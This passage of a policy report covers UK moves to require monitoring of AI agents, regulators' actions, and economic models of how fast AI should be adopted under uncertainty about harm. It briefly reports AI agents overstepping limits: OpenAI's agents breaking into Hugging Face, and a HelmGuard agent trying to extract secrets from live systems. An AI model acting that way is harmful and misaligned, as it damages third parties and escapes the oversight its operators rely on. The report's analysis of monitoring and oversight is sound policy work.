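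This distinction mattered in the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. A report from the victim alone would have described the damage without identifying its source.

A week after Narayan's speech, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* cites a 3 November factsheet under which organisations covered by the rules could also have to monitor their AI agents' actions, notify others affected by an incident and preserve evidence. These measures would need consultation and Parliament's approval.

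Jack Miller of HelmGuard, a company that monitors its own AI agents, argues in *Cyber security* that the amendment has a gap. It covers incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control", but a company that never monitored its agents has no oversight to lose. The factsheet's proposed duty to monitor would largely close this gap. Miller also wants companies to report near misses. One of HelmGuard's agents tried to obtain secrets from live systems, but the company's defences stopped the attempt, so there was no incident to report.

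A duty to monitor would require new work at many companies. LBC reports that 56% of 400 security decision-makers surveyed at British and American companies said AI agents fell outside their existing controls. More than a third had written rules about what staff must not tell an AI but no technical measures to enforce them. BlackFog, which sells technology for preventing data leaks, commissioned the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

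The British government rejected a stronger proposal from Lord Clement-Jones for an AI "kill switch". It argued that Britain can't simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. This argument is convincing for open-weight models. But Italy's ban and the US order show that a government can interrupt access to services that run on a company's own servers. That power might be worth having for emergencies, even if it wouldn't affect an attacker abroad.

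British regulators have also used their existing powers. On 16 November, four of them told ministers in writing that companies should engage with regulators before launching personal AI agents and reassess the rules whenever a product changes. By 24 November, Meta had amended the consumer terms for its agent, Muse, after talks with the competition authority, according to The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the privacy regulator. The talks changed the terms quickly, but new terms don't make an agent harder to attack.

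Around the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as upcoming. It also reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That increase came before any of the proposed duties for agents could take effect, though greater awareness may explain some of it.

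### Which instruments changed a product

The instruments differ in whether they have affected a product, created duties to publish or report, or not yet begun.

| Instrument | Effect by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Italy's emergency ban, 2023 | Stopped ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks and changed its privacy controls |
| US Commerce Department order | Led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone |
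| Ofcom's investigation | X tightened its age restrictions; no final decision |
| Talks between Meta and UK regulators | New consumer terms and voluntary monitoring |
| Italy's fine | None, because the court annulled it |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Documentation, testing and reporting duties, enforceable since August |
| California's frontier law | Published plans and incident reports |
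| White House accord | Voluntary promises of controls and audits |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration first; main duties start in January 2027 |
| UK duty to monitor agents | Proposed |

The two orders had the largest immediate effects, and each applied to services that a single company controlled. Neither is evidence that the company's security improved. Italy wanted better privacy practices, and the US order ended in private negotiations, so outsiders can't easily judge what Anthropic changed in return for restored access.

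Reporting duties may do more good than their immediate effects suggest, since incident reports could help researchers find problems that companies would otherwise keep quiet. A law can also change products before it takes effect if companies redesign them early to comply, but companies have to believe the deadline will hold. Because the EU moved a deadline six days before it was due, developers have less reason to spend money early on preparing for the December 2027 deadline.

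## Economic models of how fast adoption should go

Several economists have modelled whether people should wait to adopt a technology until researchers understand its risks. In some of their models, waiting is a mistake. The result depends mainly on how people learn about a harm, whether they can stop using the technology, and who bears the loss.

### A choice over two periods

In an example with invented numbers, a government has to decide whether hospitals should start using a new AI agent. There is an 80% chance that the agent is safe and using it would gain 10 in each of two periods, and a 20% chance that it is harmful and using it would lose 60 in each period. Both periods count equally.

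If the government doesn't know which is true, a period of use is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 on average. Hospitals should therefore never adopt the agent if nobody can learn more about it, but that conclusion changes if someone can.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait while research reveals the truth | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Adopt now and withdraw the agent if it is harmful | −4 | 8 | 4 |
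| Wait, when only use can reveal the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt now with no way to withdraw | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| Run a trial at one-tenth scale that reveals the truth | −0.4 | 8 | 7.6 |

The 8 in the second period is the 80% chance of a safe agent times its value of 10, since hospitals that know whether the agent is safe won't use a harmful one. If research can reveal this, waiting is better than adopting now. If only use can reveal it, adopting now is better, even though it loses 4 on average in the first period, because the government would learn nothing by waiting and would face the same expected loss later. Adopting now helps only if hospitals can withdraw the agent once they learn it is harmful.

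### Learning while waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) argue for delaying adoption. In their model, many industries choose between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or a wave of AI-aided cyberattacks. If the disaster happens, some industries that adopted the new technology can't go back to the old one. For example, schools might be unable to remove language models even after learning that they harm students.

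Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The paper's numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and assumes that, if one is, it will take 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

An industry should adopt the technology once the gain from using it now exceeds the expected loss:

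gain now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if stuck

Here *μ* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and *η* is the chance that the industry can't switch back. In the example these start at 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5. Their product is 0.005, so the yearly gain has to exceed 0.5% of the total loss from being stuck. As *μ* falls, the least dangerous industries adopt first and the others follow, slowly at first and then faster.

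In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The better technology spreads more slowly partly because they assume that the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so an industry stuck with a faster-growing technology suffers faster-growing losses. A short delay also matters less when the distant gains are so large.

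The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate for future gains and losses, which is 4% a year in the example. At that rate, a permanent loss that starts at 1 unit a year adds up to about 71 units if it grows by 2.6% a year, but to 500 if it grows by 3.8%. At a discount rate of 6%, the totals would be about 29 and 45, so faster growth would be a much weaker reason to wait.

The 40- and 60-year figures also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Adopting it then brings little gain at first, and the paper's formula implies no adoption for about 18 years at the lower growth rate and about nine at the higher one. If the new technology were more than 25% better from the start, the least dangerous industries would adopt it immediately under the same formula. Many businesses already find AI useful, so the example doesn't show that today's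 businesses should wait for decades.

### Learning through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how many industries adopt the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and also considers the case where harms appear only when people use AI, so that waiting delays the benefits without making anyone better informed.

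Gans finds that if people can reverse their adoption, they should adopt fully at once unless the chance of harm is too high. In the hospital example, adopting now is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 25%. If the government learned nothing from use, the limit would be about 14%. Between those two figures, the hospitals should accept an expected loss in the first period because of what they will learn from adopting.

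The advice is more mixed if adoption is irreversible. A government that would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere should hold some of it back, because it may learn too late that the AI is harmful. A government that would otherwise have rejected AI may benefit from adopting a little if the risk isn't too high, because good results could justify adopting more.

Gans's argument is more convincing for harms that depend on how people change their behaviour. A short test might show that AI makes school assessments harder, but not whether years of personalised teaching would make up for it. Many security flaws are easier to find in advance, because a researcher can attack a product before anyone relies on it. But a laboratory attack doesn't show how often criminals will use it or how much they will steal. So a company could reasonably wait for security tests before launching a product and still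 have a lot to learn afterwards.

Measures that limit the damage also affect whether adoption makes sense. Suppose hospitals keep a backup system that halves the loss from 60 to 30. A period of use is then worth 2 on average, so adopting the agent makes sense even if nobody learns whether it is harmful. Finding out that it is harmful also prevents only half as much loss. Gans concludes that preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it quickly.

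### Trials before release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a compromise in which a developer first releases a product to a limited group and then decides whether to release it to everyone. In the hospital example, a trial at one-tenth scale is worth 7.6, nearly as much as research that reveals the truth without anyone using the product.

That result assumes the trial reveals whether the agent is harmful. In Gans's model, the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of people who adopt, so a trial at one-tenth scale would detect a harmful agent only 10% of the time. If such a trial found nothing, the chance of harm would fall only from 20% to about 18%, which is still too high to justify using the agent. The government would therefore lose 0.4 on average and gain nothing.

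Guerreiro and colleagues assume that small trials are more informative than this. In one version of their formula, a trial with 1% of users has a 10% chance of producing useful information, and a trial with 10% of users has a 32% chance. Small trials are probably good at finding faults that affect every user, but they are likely to be worse at finding attacks that criminals will develop only once millions of people use the product. A security trial therefore needs both ordinary users and people who try to break the product.

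The paper's real-world example is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos. Giving defenders a head start could have justified the restriction even if Anthropic had expected to learn nothing from the first users.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that an irreversible release leaves no second decision to make, so a trial has no value. That seems too strict. If the hospitals in the one-tenth trial could never stop using the agent, the trial would still be worth 6.4, because the other nine-tenths could decline to adopt the agent if it proved harmful.

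### Firms that bear only part of the loss

The calculations so far count everyone's losses, but a company may count only its own. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose the agent's developer receives the whole benefit of 10 but bears only 30 of the loss of 60. Launching now and withdrawing the agent if it is harmful is worth 10 to the developer, while waiting for research is worth 8. The developer therefore launches, although waiting is worth 8 to society and launching only 4. The developer will make this choice whenever it bears less than 40 of the 60.

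Acemoglu and Lensman find the same problem in their model. Firms decide when to adopt by the same rule society would use, but they count less of the damage, so they adopt too early. The wrong industries may also adopt first. For example, AI-generated disinformation on social media might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, which would then have little reason to delay adoption.

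A government could tax each industry by the amount of expected harm its firms ignore. In theory this corrects their decisions, but the government would have to know the likely damage in every industry. A simpler option is to ban AI temporarily in the most dangerous industries and let the others decide whether to use it.

Guerreiro and colleagues add that taxes can fail when developers and regulators disagree about the risk. Suppose a developer has to pay for the full loss of 60 but believes the chance of harm is 5%, not 20%. It expects to gain 6.5 from the first period of use, so it launches immediately. The possibility of bankruptcy makes having to pay for harm even less of a deterrent, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

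Taxing the developer in advance doesn't solve this either, because the right tax would depend on what the developer believes, and an optimistic developer could pay less by pretending to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues instead want regulators to limit the number of users in a trial and then approve or withdraw the product. This policy works without knowing the developer's beliefs, but the researchers judge its results by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is wrong about the risk, the policy could keep a useful product off the market.

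### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People usually learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. A regulator caps how far a firm can scale up its technology by each date, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. For example, the regulator might allow one million users this quarter and plan to allow five million in the next. If reports of serious harm came in, it would keep the limit at one million. It couldn't lower the limit, because in the model firms can't reverse an increase in scale.

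Such a cap can work even if the firm knows more than the regulator. Firms in the model are more willing to gamble than society is, because they receive more of the gains or bear less of the harm. If even such a firm stays below the cap, it probably has or expects bad news, and society benefits from its caution too. The regulator therefore only has to stop the firm from going too fast.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how much it likes risk. For a technology with a finite number of levels, they also prove that it is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. A threat to ban a product forever, for example, does little good if everyone expects the regulator to give in once the product looks safe.

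The proofs assume a single firm and a cap that the firm can't evade. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it. They also extend the model to cases where waiting gives people time to develop defences. A cap could then be worthwhile even if nobody learned more about the danger, as long as engineers used the time to make the product safer.

In June 2026 they judged that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them had taught people a great deal. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in shows how quickly an adaptive limit might have to change, though it doesn't prove that a pause in 2023 would have been right.

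### When a better model makes wide deployment less attractive

Security can also hold back a company that thinks only of its own profit. In the model of Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, a company chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it. A more capable model does more useful work, but Choi assumes that the company also gives it more access to data and systems, so that a break-in does more damage. When the risk is large enough for the company to spend money on defence, its best level of deployment is:

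*θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*)

Here *θ* is the model's capability, *μ* is how well the company has organised itself to use AI, and *λ* is how costly a breach would be. The benefit rises at a constant rate with capability, while the security cost rises steeply at first and then more slowly. If breaches are costly enough, the best level of deployment therefore falls as models improve and later rises again. The table gives Choi's results for two industries on an arbitrary scale.

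| Model's capability | Best deployment, retail (*λ* = 0.71) | Best deployment, healthcare (*λ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.63 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 4.23 | 1.68 |

A company in the falling part of this range might do best to keep its older model. Choi calculates *λ* by comparing each industry's average breach cost with the global average, which is set to 1. The fall can occur only when *λ* is above 1, so whether it can occur in a given industry depends partly on the choice of scale. The results illustrate the argument but don't show that real hospitals should avoid better models.

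The company can avoid this problem by limiting what the AI can access. Choi finds that better models no longer reduce deployment if they get no more access than the old model had. Several US banks took this approach after the Hugging Face incident.

A company that limits deployment because of security risks may still deploy more than is best for society. In one of Choi's examples, a breach at a financial firm costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm. The firm chooses a deployment level of 1.84. If a regulator can limit deployment but not control the firm's security spending, the best level for society is 0.26.

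### Competition between developers

None of these models includes a race between developers. Suppose two developers have equal chances of winning a prize worth 100. If one speeds up, its chance rises to 60%, but the extra danger reduces each developer's expected payoff by 6. The developer that speeds up gains 10 in expected winnings and loses 6 from the danger, so it has a reason to speed up. The other has the same reason. If both speed up, their chances return to 50%, and each is worse off by 12 than if neither had.

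*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to developing more capable models. In the model, racing developers finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would finish in 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

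Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and presents them as assumptions, not estimates. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then sets the strength of competition in the model to produce that choice. At the resulting speed, developers accept about 11 times as much added danger for each month saved as they would without a prize for arriving first. The model is built to attribute this difference to competition, so it can't show how important competition is in reality.

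The share attributed to competition also depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes competition first, over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk disappears. Competition explains 65% of the gap when averaged over both orders, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. In the example with two developers, either removing the prize or making each developer pay for the danger to both would stop them from speeding up, so the calculation attributes the effect to whichever change comes first.

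Delay helps in Gan's model because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. If safety research produced nothing, slower development would only mean living with dangerous models for longer.

Giving safety research more computing power while the race continues helps less than slowing down. If every developer raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. This result depends on Gan's assumption that five times as much computing power makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast. If safety researchers made better use of extra computing power, giving them more would compare better with slowing down.

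A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than it would under a rule that binds all developers, because its rivals slow only partly in response. Gan expects the White House accord to leave the pace unchanged, since it requires audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan also summarises Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which developers find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide what their models can do. Outside evaluators could help with this even without the power to stop a training run.

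Sharing all research findings immediately would also end the race in Gan's model, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, developers publish late and keep some work private. The model covers only the danger of losing control of AI, so it leaves out the risk that criminals could use the published findings.

### How to test the models

These papers rely mainly on assumed numbers. Choi notes that no dataset records how much access companies give AI systems of different abilities. The table lists an important assumption in each model and an observation that would support or undermine it.

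| Model | Assumption behind the result | Observation that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | People learn about a danger equally fast however many adopt | Whether researchers find serious harms as early in rarely used products as in popular ones |
| Gans | Harms appear only through use | The share of serious harms that thorough testing missed and wide use revealed |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Small trials are informative, and developers underestimate harm | Whether limited releases and developers' forecasts predict the incidents that follow wide release |
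| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Firms that stay below a cap do so because of the risk | Whether products that firms held back turned out to be more harmful than those they scaled up to the limit |
| Choi | Companies give more capable models more access | Whether upgrades increase deployment less where breaches are costly, and whether strict access controls remove the difference |
| Gan | Arriving first brings a large reward | Whether early releases win lasting market share, and whether developers slow down when a rival is delayed |

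Researchers found flaws in Recall before launch, when Microsoft could still withdraw it, and users would have borne much of the loss from a theft. Under the models, these conditions justify the delay that followed outside criticism. Researchers could also have tested the Model Context Protocol without wide use, but nobody could withdraw it once thousands of developers had built on it and exposed other people's data. The models therefore support a limited trial before it spread.
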